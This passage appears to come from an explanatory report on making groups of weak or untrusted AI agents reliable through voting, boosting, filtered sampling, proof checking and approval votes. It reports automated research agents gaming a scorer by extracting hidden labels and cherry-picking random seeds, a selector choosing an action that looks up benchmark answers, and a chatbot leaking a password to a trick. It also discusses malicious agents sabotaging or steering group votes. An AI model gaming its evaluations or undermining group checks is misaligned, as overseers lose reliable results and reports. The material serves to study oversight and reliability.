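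If ε is one-sixth or more, each vote adds more error than it removes, and repeated voting drives the output towards a coin toss. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, credit Hajek and Weller with proving in 1991 that one-sixth is the exact limit for formulas built from three-input parts. A formula is a circuit in which each part passes its output to only one other part. Evans and Schulman worked out the limit for parts with any odd number of inputs, and for five inputs it is 7/30, about 23%.

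A whole computer is harder to protect than a single vote, because the parts that do the computing also fail and can combine errors from several inputs. Von Neumann proved that one construction would work, but it needed parts that failed less than 0.73% of the time. It also roughly tripled the number of parts for each additional step in the longest chain of operations, so a ten-step chain would need about 59,000 parts. He called this impractical and instead carried each signal on a large bundle of wires, with voting parts along the way to correct the bundle. He shuffled the wires between votes so that copies of one error wouldn't all reach the same voting part. Engineers adopted the simpler three-copy scheme, which Lyons and Vanderkulk analysed for computers in 1962 under the name triple-modular redundancy.

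In a group of AI agents, the selector counts the votes. An ordinary program can count identical short answers almost without error. But if the answers are paragraphs, another model may have to decide which ones agree, and its mistakes limit how reliable the group can be.

### Boosting

In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked a similar question about classifiers, which are programs that sort examples into categories. They wanted to know whether a learning algorithm whose classifiers do only slightly better than guessing could be turned into one whose classifiers are as accurate as anyone likes. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it could, and the methods that do this became known as boosting. Kearns had already argued against the obvious approach of running the weak algorithm many times and taking a majority vote, because the vote will be wrong wherever every run makes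 the same mistake.

Boosting makes the classifiers differ by changing how much each training example counts. Hsu (2020) explains in *Boosting* that the original algorithm must produce a classifier with an error rate slightly below one half whichever examples carry the most weight, including the hardest ones. The condition is usually written as a requirement that the examples each classifier gets right carry at least ½ + γ of the total weight, where γ is the classifier's advantage over guessing.

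AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, starts by weighting all training examples equally. After each round it raises the weights of the examples that the latest classifier got wrong, lowers the other weights, and trains another classifier. In *AdaBoost*, Hsu writes the reweighting as multiplying each weight by exp(−α·y·h) and then rescaling the weights to sum to one. Here y is the true label, +1 or −1, and h is the classifier's prediction, so y·h is +1 when the prediction is right and −1 when it is wrong. α is ½ ln((½ + γ)/(½ − γ)), with γ measured for that round's classifier.

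If a first classifier correctly labels 600 of 1,000 emails as spam or not spam, its γ is 0.1 and its α is about 0.2. AdaBoost then multiplies the weight of each of the 400 misclassified emails by about 1.22 and the weight of each of the others by about 0.82, so that the two groups have equal total weight. A copy of the first classifier would now score 50%, which isn't good enough, so the second classifier has to correctly label some of the emails the first got wrong. After the last round, the classifiers vote on each email, with each vote weighted by that classifier's α.

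If every classifier has an advantage of at least γ, the final vote gets at most a share exp(−2γ²T) of the training examples wrong after T rounds. Boyd-Graber adds in *Boosting* that AdaBoost doesn't require γ or T in advance. With γ = 0.1 and T = 200, the bound is e⁻⁴, or about 1.8%. After 346 rounds it falls below one in 1,000, so the vote must classify all 1,000 training emails correctly.

The same formula bounds the error of independent voters. If 200 voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is wrong with probability at most e⁻⁴. Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters err independently. Boosting instead gets its guarantee by making each classifier work on the mistakes of earlier ones.

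Boosting doesn't carry over directly to weakly helpful agents because its reweighting step uses the true label y. Without that label, the algorithm can't determine which emails to emphasise. An overseer using iterated amplification wants help with questions whose answers nobody knows. Developers could boost on questions with known answers and then apply the resulting group to the unanswered ones, but the bound covers only the training examples, and the new questions may well be harder.

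Boosting also trains a new classifier in every round, whereas a fixed agent rerun on the questions it got wrong may repeat its mistakes. Berend and Kontorovich point to this difference when comparing AdaBoost with their own voting rule. The weights in the two methods look very similar, since AdaBoost's weight α is half of log(p/(1 − p)) for a classifier that is right on a share p of the weighted examples. But AdaBoost's learners have access to labelled examples, while the experts in the voting problem are "static".

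### A million steps without an error

In a long task, it matters whether agents vote on each step or only on the finished result. The surgeon who misreads one chart in ten has only a 35% chance of reading ten correctly. If three such surgeons each read all ten charts, at least two of them will get all ten right only 28% of the time. If they vote on each chart instead, the majority will be right on all ten about 75% of the time.

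Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using a system named MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

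MAKER assigns each agent a single move. The agent is a fresh call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. It receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system then passes that move and position to the next agent, which receives no earlier history.

Keeping each agent's task short should reduce its errors, since models become less reliable as they accumulate text. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) measured this effect by comparing 24-step and 48-step chains of calculations that began with the same 24 steps. The model did worse on those steps in the longer chain in 65 of 100 cases, better in 17 and equally well in 18.

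MAKER also filters answers before counting them. It discards any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, the small units of text that a model produces, and asks again. Short answers were wrong about one time in 1,000, while those longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten. Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but long and malformed answers tended to produce errors on the same steps, where two wrong votes could easily coincide. Discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

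The system then collects votes until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Meyerson and colleagues call this rule first-to-ahead-by-k, and they set *k* to 3. The run solved the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move. The first three votes settled the great majority of steps, though one step took 18 rounds.

### How large a lead is enough?

The chance that the right answer wins follows from a short argument. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, with *w* votes against it and *w* + *k* for it. Its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now swap every vote. The rival wins the new sequence, which has probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). Dividing the first by the second gives (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever the value of *w*. Every winning sequence has a losing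 partner of this kind, so the same ratio gives the overall odds that the right answer wins. As a probability, this is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

A task with *s* steps succeeds only if every vote picks the right answer, so its chance of success is this expression raised to the power *s*.

If each vote is 99% accurate, the odds against the wrong answer winning a step are 99^k to 1. With *k* = 3 that is about 970,000 to 1, so a run of 1,048,575 steps would have about one mistake on average and about a 34% chance of finishing without any. With *k* = 4 the odds are about 96 million to 1, and the chance of finishing without a mistake is about 99%. The actual run needed only *k* = 3 because the model was right more than 99% of the time.

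The table applies the formula to agents of different accuracy. It shows the smallest lead that gives at least a 95% chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle, and the average number of votes per step, which is roughly *k*/(2p − 1).

| Accuracy of one vote | Lead needed (*k*) | Chance of finishing | Votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 99.9% | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 98.9% | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 97.6% | 10 |
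| 75% | 16 | 97.6% | 32 |
| 60% | 42 | 95.9% | 210 |
| 51% | 421 | 95.0% | 21,000 |

In theory, an agent that is right only 60% of the time on every step could solve the puzzle with about 220 million calls, and one that is right 51% of the time would need about 22 billion. Task length affects the required lead much less than accuracy does, because the lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy, a task a thousand times longer needs a lead only one or two votes larger.

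Giving each agent more steps makes voting much more expensive, because two answers count as the same only if they match in full. If the winning answer must lead by the same number of votes, Meyerson and colleagues' formula makes the total cost proportional to 1/p^(m−1), where *p* is the accuracy per step and *m* is the number of steps per agent. At 99% accuracy, the total cost is about 2.7 times as high with 100 steps per agent as with one, and about 23,000 times as high with 1,000.

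### What the puzzle supplied

The Towers of Hanoi is an unusually convenient task for MAKER. Every agent received a strategy that works for any even number of disks, so the experiment tested whether agents could follow a plan rather than find one. Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version that splits up problems itself. They tested it on multiplication with large numbers, but describe the results only as promising.

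The division into steps was also obvious, and given the strategy, each step had exactly one right answer, so the researchers could count votes by looking for exact matches. This would not work for legal advice, because two good paragraphs would almost never match. The researchers also knew the correct move for every position, so they could measure the model's accuracy in advance and use it to choose *k*. An overseer could not do this for a problem that nobody has solved.

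A short computer program can also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they wanted to find out how far a system of language models could go without an error.

They also see a possible safety benefit. An agent that handles one tiny step has a narrow view of the world and is easier to audit, and running several agents independently on each step makes it harder for them to collude. But the experiment doesn't test this, because the model's errors were accidental. The experiment is an example of reliability amplification, and the formula assumes that nothing is trying to make the wrong answer win.

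The formula also requires the model to give the right answer more often than any single wrong answer at every step. If a model gets one step right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, voting until one answer leads by three votes yields the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers that to less than 2%. Extra votes therefore make failure on that step almost certain, and one wrong step ruins the whole task.

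*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) compares MAKER with methods from coding theory, the study of how to send messages reliably over noisy channels. It finds that both have the same general structure of small steps with cross-checks between them. But MAKER checks by sampling again and comparing, whereas the coding-theory methods use fixed logical tests that certify each result.

### A shorter puzzle with harder steps

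*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested single-step agents with the same voting rule on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Two blocks of *n* coloured pieces must swap places along a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt supplied the best strategy, as in the MAKER experiment.

The solutions are much shorter, with only 168 moves for 12 pieces a side, but the errors were less evenly spread. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any step. On Checkers Jumping it made almost no errors on most steps, but with 12 or more pieces a side it got a few of them wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 did the same with 15 pieces a side. On those steps the models kept giving the same wrong answer, so extra votes didn't help. Pushkin and Abbé left out MAKER's filter for long and malformed answers, and say it is unclear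 how well it would catch errors that a model makes confidently.

Isolating each step was part of the problem, because an agent that sees only the current position can't notice that its move leads to trouble three moves later, and the system can't undo a wrong move once it accepts it. Pushkin and Abbé's alternative, LEAD, first collects several independent votes on the next move and accepts the move if all the votes agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it. LEAD keeps only the predictions that agree with the moves already made and counts each as a vote for the current move it implies. It repeats this process until one move leads by three votes.

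Looking ahead made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy steps and more accurate on the hardest ones. With LEAD, it could solve puzzles with up to 13 pieces a side, or 195 moves, whereas strict single-step decomposition failed beyond 11. GPT-5.2 sometimes did better on the larger puzzles when it could choose how many moves to make before restarting from the latest position. After one correct move, it was more likely to get the following ones right, including some it usually got wrong when it started from them. The hard steps also differed considerably between models, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that a group of different models might get past steps where many copies of one model fail.

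## How much can be gained by generating many attempts and filtering them?

Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. Filtering can still succeed if the right answer appears at least once and the filter recognises it. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) studied how much a weak model gains from making many attempts and choosing one, without further training, in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*.

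### Coverage and identifiability

The gain depends on coverage, which is the chance that at least one attempt is good, and on identifiability, which is how well the selector can tell good attempts from bad ones. More attempts improve coverage, but Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that they don't necessarily improve identifiability.

To see how the proof works, imagine a hundred identical numbered bottles of medicine, one of which has spoiled. An agent picks bottles at random, so 99% of its picks are good and coverage is nearly perfect. A selector has to choose between bottles 4 and 9. To beat chance, it must choose bottle 9 more than half the time when bottle 4 is spoiled, and bottle 4 more than half the time when bottle 9 is. But it sees the same thing in both cases, so it chooses bottle 9 equally often in both and can't meet both requirements. Watching the agent pick another million bottles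 doesn't help, because the agent picks each bottle equally often whichever one has spoiled.

Voting selects the most frequent answer, but here an answer's frequency is not evidence of its quality. The selector needs another source of evidence, such as a laboratory test, a proof checker or a reviewer who knows something about the task.

### Critics and comparators

The evidence used to filter attempts can be weak. In the procedure that Sunkaraneni and colleagues analyse, an agent makes *k* attempts. A critic examines each attempt separately *m* times, and a single rejection removes it. A comparator then votes *r* times on which attempt is better in each pair of survivors, and the majority decides. The attempt that wins the most pairs becomes the output.

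Suppose three good attempts and two bad ones pass the critic. If the comparator prefers every good attempt to every bad one, each good attempt gets at least two wins and each bad attempt gets at most one. The attempt with the most wins is therefore good, even if the comparator can't reliably rank the good attempts against each other.

Let α be the chance that one attempt is good, β the chance that the critic rejects a bad attempt on one look, and ½ + σ the chance that the comparator prefers the good attempt in a mixed pair. The procedure then fails with probability at most

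(1 − α)^k + k²(1 − β)^m e^(−2rσ²).

The first term is the chance that every attempt is bad. The second covers cases where a bad attempt gets past both the critic and the comparator.

Suppose an agent is right 20% of the time, a critic catches a bad attempt 30% of the time, and a comparator is right 60% of the time. With 20 attempts, ten critic checks per attempt and 401 votes per pair, the first term is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%, and the second is 400 × 0.7^10 × e^(−8.02), or about 0.4%. The group therefore succeeds more than 98% of the time, compared with 20% for the agent alone. But the critic would leave about nine pairs to compare on average, so one answer would take roughly 3,800 comparator votes.

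The bound assumes that the attempts are independent, as are the critic's repeated checks of the same attempt and the comparator's repeated votes on the same pair. It also requires the comparator to be better than chance on every mixed pair, not just on average, because extra votes can't correct a consistent mistake.

Another assumption is that the critic never rejects a good attempt. If it rejected a good attempt on 1% of looks, ten looks would add as much as ten percentage points to the bound, far more than the other two terms combined. Repeating the critic is useful only if it very rarely makes this mistake.

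For a task with several steps, the group can run the procedure at each step. The chance that the whole task fails is then at most the number of steps times the bound for one step. Doubling the attempts to 40 and the critic's looks to 20 lowers the bound in the example to about 0.06% per step, so a hundred-step task would fail at most about 6% of the time.

But the selector then has to recognise a good step in unfinished work, which can be much harder than recognising a good result. Sunkaraneni and colleagues show this with logic circuits. Testing whether a complete set of inputs makes a circuit output "true" is quick, but deciding whether a partial set can still be completed to do so is as hard as any problem in NP. Their experiments mostly test selection among finished outputs.

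### From 67% to 76%

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. Each task gives the agent a description of a fault and a copy of the code, and hidden tests check whether the agent's patch fixes the fault. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the tasks in one attempt. When it made eight attempts, at least one patch was correct on 79.0% of the tasks, which is the score a perfect selector would get. The critic and comparator, which had no access to the hidden tests, reached 76.4%.

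Sunkaraneni and colleagues describe this as recovering 78% of the available gain, since selection added 9.4 points out of a possible 12. That figure is slightly high because the 67.0% baseline comes from a separate run. The eight attempts in the pool averaged 68.4%, and selection recovered about 75% of the gain available above that average.

The comparator was also GPT-5.4 nano, so a weak model could choose well among its own attempts. It judged each pair in both orders, and a patch had to win both times, so it couldn't win just by being shown first. Choosing the patch most similar to the others scored only 70.0%. Most of the gain came from the comparator, which reached 75.8% without the critic. Discarding patches that the critic never approved in five reviews raised the score to 76.4%. Requiring approval in all five reviews gave only 76.0%, because this threw out some good patches.

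Selection was cheap because writing a patch took far more computation than judging one. One vote per pair brought the score to 75.5% for a total of $0.97 per task, three votes brought it to 76.2% for $1.10, and fifteen brought it to 75.9% for $1.85. The comparator was probably repeating the same mistakes, since the extra votes should have removed most of the remaining selection errors if votes were independent and better than chance on every pair.

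The table gives results for other models and tasks. The simple rule selects by similarity to the other patches on SWE-bench, by majority vote on the two sets of mathematics problems, and by the tests supplied with each problem on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The last column shows the learned selector's gain over a single attempt as a share of the gain a perfect selector would give.

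| Task and model making the attempts | One attempt | Simple rule | Learned selector | Perfect selector | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (harder problems), Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% | 58.6% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 85% |
| GSM-Plus (school mathematics), Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.1% | 66.9% | 75.5% | 83.6% | 77% |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 67.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 46% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.2% | 75.2% | 75.2% | 81.0% | 46% |
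| miniF2F-hard (formal proofs), Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 19.5% | – | 25.0% | 32.3% | 43% |
| SWE-bench, Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 62.6% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 27% |

The gain on miniF2F could be due to chance (p = 0.064). The gains in mathematics are much clearer. On MATH, a selector with 1.7 billion parameters, smaller than the model solving the problems, added far more than a majority vote.

The selector closed more of the gap where it was better at comparing answers. With ties counted as half right, the comparator was right about 90% of the time on MATH, 88% on GSM-Plus and 68% on LiveCodeBench. These tasks differ in many other ways, so Sunkaraneni and colleagues also ran a cleaner test. They kept the same SWE-bench patches from Qwen3.6-27B but gave the comparator access to the project's code, instead of only the fault description and the two patches. Its accuracy rose from 54% to 59%, the share of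 tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, and the share of the gap closed rose from 24% to 40%. Because the attempts were the same, the improvement came entirely from better identifiability.

### When selection does harm

A comparator that is wrong more often than right does worse the more often it votes, as with Condorcet's voters. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found a harmful comparator on CommonGen, where the model must write text that includes every concept on a list. The model's first attempt succeeded 80.5% of the time, but selection with critics and comparators reduced this to 73.0%. Critics alone scored 80.7%, so the damage came from the comparator, whose choices didn't match the requirement to include every concept. An overseer without an answer key would have seen only that the agents agreed on which text was best.

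Filtering with a critic can also make the results worse. When Qwen3.6-27B judged SWE-bench patches one at a time, it rejected 4% of the wrong ones and 6% of the right ones. On the Gemma patches, the comparator did better than a random choice but worse than picking the shortest patch, which scored 62.8%. Picking the shortest patch isn't reliable either. It scored 29.4% on patches from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where a random choice would have scored 53.8%.

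On Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, a learned selector was unnecessary. It raised the success rate from 59.5% to 99.0% by choosing among five attempts, but an ordinary program that checks whether a plan works did equally well on the same attempts. Making the attempts and running the checker used 18 million tokens, compared with about 114 million for making the attempts and using the learned selector.

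### Blind spots

On SWE-bench, the full system with GPT-5.4 nano failed on 118 tasks. For 105 of them, all eight attempts were wrong, so no selector could have helped. The other 13 had a correct patch that the system didn't select. A perfect selector, which picks a correct patch whenever there is one, would score 79.0% with eight attempts and only 79.2% with 16.

Some of those tasks may be blind spots, where the agent has no chance of producing a good answer. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on 60% of tasks, a 20% chance on 25% of them and no chance on the remaining 15%. With a perfect selector, it solves 59% of tasks in one attempt and 81% in eight. With more attempts, it approaches but never exceeds 85%.

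Experiments can't easily distinguish a blind spot from a very low success rate. If an agent solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, 16 attempts will almost always fail, just as they would on a blind spot. The difference matters because the agent would eventually solve the low-odds task with many more attempts, whereas a true blind spot requires a different agent, different tools or a way to break the task up. Adding a second model helps only if it can solve some of the tasks that the first one can't.

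### Pressing too hard on an imperfect score

If a good answer is possible, an overseer might try to find it by generating more attempts or applying a stricter check. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a system that does both. Several copies of a model vote on an answer, and if too few approve, the system generates a new answer and the copies vote again.

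In one test, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and GPT-4o-mini answered wrongly 62% of the time. With six checkers, this fell to 15.6%, at about 6.6 times the cost. In the other test, a customer-service chatbot revealed a secret password in 22% of its replies to a particular trick, and checking reduced this to 3.2%. On the mathematics problem, an individual checker approved only 73% of right answers and also approved 21% of wrong ones.

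Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially with the resources used if at least one good answer has a higher approval rate than every bad answer. This condition is demanding because even one rare bad answer can break it. Stricter checks favour the answers with the highest approval rates, so if a bad answer has the highest, they eventually leave mostly that answer. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can rule this out when the number of possible answers is enormous.

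Generating more attempts can make the result worse if the filter makes mistakes. This problem is well known from best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one scored highest by a reward model, a model trained to estimate how good an answer is. Suppose 20% of an agent's answers are good, and the reward model ranks answers correctly except for one in a thousand, which is bad but scores slightly higher than any good answer. Best-of-N succeeds if the N answers include a good one and none of these misleading ones. The success rate is 20% with one attempt and 97% with 24. With 1,000 attempts, there is usually a misleading answer and it gets selected, so the success rate falls to 37%. With 5,000, it falls below 1%.

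Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version of this result. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the gap between best-of-N and an ideal procedure is at most

C/N + √(N × ε²).

Here ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the agent's ordinary answers, and C measures how rare good answers are. If the ideal procedure returns only good answers and 20% of the agent's answers are good, C is 1/0.2, or 5. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a good answer is more likely to turn up. The second term grows, because the reward model is more likely to make a serious mistake in a larger batch. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss grows with √N, so a more careful proof could not remove the second term.

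The same pattern appeared on school mathematics problems. As the number of attempts (N) increased, accuracy rose and then fell, but the reward model's score for the chosen answers stayed high, so an overseer watching only the score would have had no reason to stop increasing N.

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that picks an answer at random instead of always taking the top-scoring one. It favours high scores but limits how much more likely any answer can become. If the limit is ten times an answer's original frequency, the algorithm picks the misleading answers in the example at most 1% of the time, however many attempts the agent makes. They prove that the method's guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. The best limit depends on how accurate the reward model is, which developers may not know.

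Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, offer a way to estimate when to stop. Right answers may score higher on average, but if the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, the highest score in a large enough batch will belong to a wrong one. For bell-shaped distributions, the two sides draw level at roughly

N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

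where μ is the average score, σ is the spread, and the subscripts stand for correct and wrong. Suppose right answers score one point higher on average and have a spread of 1. If wrong answers have a spread of 1.4, the crossover comes at about 23 attempts. If their spread is 1.2, it comes at about 270,000. Small differences in the reward model therefore decide whether over-selection is an immediate problem or a negligible one.

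Yano and colleagues found that real reward models gave right answers higher scores on average, but that the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Their stopping rule estimates both distributions from the scores alone, without knowing which answers are right. It improved accuracy in the cases where extra attempts were harmful. The rule treats the higher-scoring group as correct, so it can fail if wrong answers score higher on average.

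Earlier work cited in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that combining several reward models also reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Some selectors cause little trouble in practice. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a model chose among several possible actions at each turn of a task. A judge found cheating in only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts, and selection didn't make it significantly more common. In one of the 17, though, the selector picked the cheating action, which was an attempt to look up the expected answer in the benchmark's online code.

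### Nine automated researchers

An agent that can see its score may learn to exploit the scoring method, which makes over-selection worse. This happened in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open research problem. The agents had to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, some of which were wrong. They worked in parallel, shared their findings, and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked.

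The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered, where 0 meant no improvement over the weak model and 1 meant matching the strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

Part of the reason was that the agents covered a wider range of ideas. When Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different research direction, the group improved faster and reached a higher final score than when the agents started without one. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas.

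The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they did not need the weak model's labels. On the coding questions, they wrote and ran tests to see which solutions worked. They extracted hidden labels from the scoring system by submitting the same predictions twice, with one answer changed, and comparing the scores.

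Another trick was to train a method with many random seeds, which are the starting numbers for the random parts of training, and keep the best result. This is best-of-N with attempts that differ only by chance. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 runs will score about 0.13 above the average without any improvement in the method.

Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tests hard to cheat on, but predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was as low as around ten across hundreds of hours of work.

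Some of the progress was real, since the best method also worked on math and coding data that the agents hadn't used to develop it. Another promising method worked on math but not on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which could be noise. They suspect that they hadn't drawn out the larger model's knowledge well enough. They recommend judging such methods on new datasets whose scores the agents have had no chance to exploit.

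### Proofs that a computer can check

Selection can be much more aggressive when bad outputs almost never pass the check. For example, agents can write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, verifies every step. The kernel rejects a nearly correct proof as reliably as nonsense, so generating a million attempts doesn't make a false theorem any more likely to pass.

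In the miniF2F experiment, the learned selector, which had no access to Lean's verdicts, picked a valid proof from five attempts for 25.0% of the problems. Running Lean on the same attempts would have found one for 32.3%, the score of a perfect selector, because the test used Lean's verdicts to define perfect selection.

In December 2026, Google DeepMind used this kind of check on work by teams of agents. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes a system called Cogentic, which coordinated agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. They proved one case of a set of 1980s predictions about number systems in which factorisation is not unique. For example, 6 factors only as 2 × 3 in the ordinary whole numbers, but in a system that includes √−5, it also factors as (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

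A class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails in a number system. The agents proved that the part of the class group linked to the number 5 has an average size of exactly 2 across number systems built from square roots of negative numbers. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that mathematicians had settled the corresponding question for the number 3 in 1971. For 5, they had not been able to show that the average was finite. The two papers run to 261 pages. Cogentic also wrote Lean versions of their main theorems, and Google DeepMind reported that these passed the check without any added assumptions.

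A proof checker can check work that is too long for anyone to read. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians could trust the result before anyone understood the argument. The Lean community certified the proof the next day, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians had run several different proof checkers on it.

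People still have to check a few things. Torres lists four questions from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. The first is the hardest to automate. If an agent writes both the statement and the proof, it could correctly prove something slightly different from what the overseer wanted. But a person can read a few lines of statement far more easily than millions of lines of proof. Lean also accepts a placeholder for a missing proof, so checkers have to confirm that none remains. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* does this for a proof that Claude completed in about eleven days.

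With such a reliable filter, coverage becomes the main limit. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports a large test of agents that write proofs and check them in Lean. The best agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. A simpler agent that only alternated between writing and checking solved the same Erdős problems, but cost more on the hardest ones. On the great majority of problems, neither agent produced a proof that Lean accepted.

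A proof checker also works regardless of the motives of the agent that wrote the proof. If eight of the ten agents in Christiano's crowd were malicious, the overseer could safely accept a proof from any of them, as long as it proved the right statement and the checker had no exploitable bug. Few of the tasks an overseer might delegate can be checked this way. Nobody has a formal statement of what makes a good transit system or sound medical advice, so the overseer has to rely on selectors that a malicious agent may be able to fool.

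## How can a few malicious agents be kept from deciding the result?

Agents that make accidental mistakes tend to give different wrong answers, so the correct answer can often still win a vote. A malicious agent can choose the most harmful answer, argue for it, and behave well until a question is important enough to sabotage. A group that may contain such an agent needs a rule that prevents any single agent from deciding the result, because nobody knows which one is malicious.

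### An approval vote among three agents

Christiano proposed one such rule in 2016 as a method of reliability amplification. In his model, the overseer draws three agents at random. Each is an adversary with probability ε and is otherwise benign, meaning that it doesn't work against the overseer on any input. The agents talk for a while, and then each proposes an action. Each agent then approves as many of the three proposals as it likes. The group takes the action with the most approvals and breaks ties at random.

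Suppose three agents, one of them malicious, each draft a reply to a supplier who disputes an invoice. The two benign agents write different but reasonable replies, and the malicious one admits a debt the company doesn't owe. If the benign agents approve each other's drafts and reject the third, each reasonable reply gets at least two approvals and the bad one gets at most one. If every agent approves only its own draft, the three tie, and the bad reply wins a third of the time. The vote therefore helps only if benign agents can recognise good work that isn't their own.

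With ε at 1%, three draws include exactly one adversary about 2.9% of the time, and two or more about 0.03% of the time. Picking one of the proposals at random fails 1% of the time, which is no better than using a single agent. If a lone adversary fools the group only one time in ten, the failure rate is 0.1 × 2.9% plus 0.03%, or about 0.3%. Holding the same vote among three such groups would lower the rate to about 0.1% with nine agents, and another level would lower it to 0.03% with 27, provided the groups are as hard to fool as the individual agents were.

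Under the model's assumptions, agents turn bad at random, whatever the input. One reader asked Christiano why they would turn bad at random instead of in response to particular inputs. If nearly every copy fails on an input, this vote makes a bad result more likely, as any other vote would.

### What the vote depends on

Engineers can run a computation three times and take the majority because it has one right output, but the supplier's letter has many good replies. Christiano gives the case of an agent that picks at random among 100 answers, 99 good and one bad. If agents with different good answers can't agree that the others' answers are also good, nothing distinguishes the bad answer, and no procedure can reduce the failure rate below 1%. The selector in the spoiled medicine bottle example was stuck for the same reason.

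Tasks with several steps add a further difficulty, because an agent's first step may make sense only as part of a plan that it alone knows. Suppose the three agents are organising an office move. Agent A wants to book the removal vans first, because it intends to move everyone in one weekend. The others approve, but they had been planning a gradual move. If A later fails, they can't continue its plan because they don't know it, and if they defer to A, the group is no safer than A alone. Christiano proposes that the agents work out a shared plan that is as good as any private one, so that those who remain can continue it. He thought it would also be enough if any two agents could share a plan and the third could settle disputes between them.

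The agents must also be about equally able. In a discussion between two friendly humans and a malicious superintelligence, the superintelligence will probably have far more influence than its one vote gives it. If an adversary always gets its way, the group fails whenever it contains one, so when ε is 1%, using three agents instead of one raises the risk of failure from 1% to about 3%. Even an adversary whose own proposal always loses can decide which of the other two wins, because its approval gives one of them three votes to the other's two. If it is much cleverer than the other agents, it can choose whichever proposal contains a mistake they have overlooked.

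Discussion also takes time. Agents that spend half of a one-day task criticising one another's proposals have only half a day left for their own work. The group becomes more reliable but somewhat less capable, and Christiano hoped that capability amplification would more than make up for the capability lost to the vote.

### Consensus sampling

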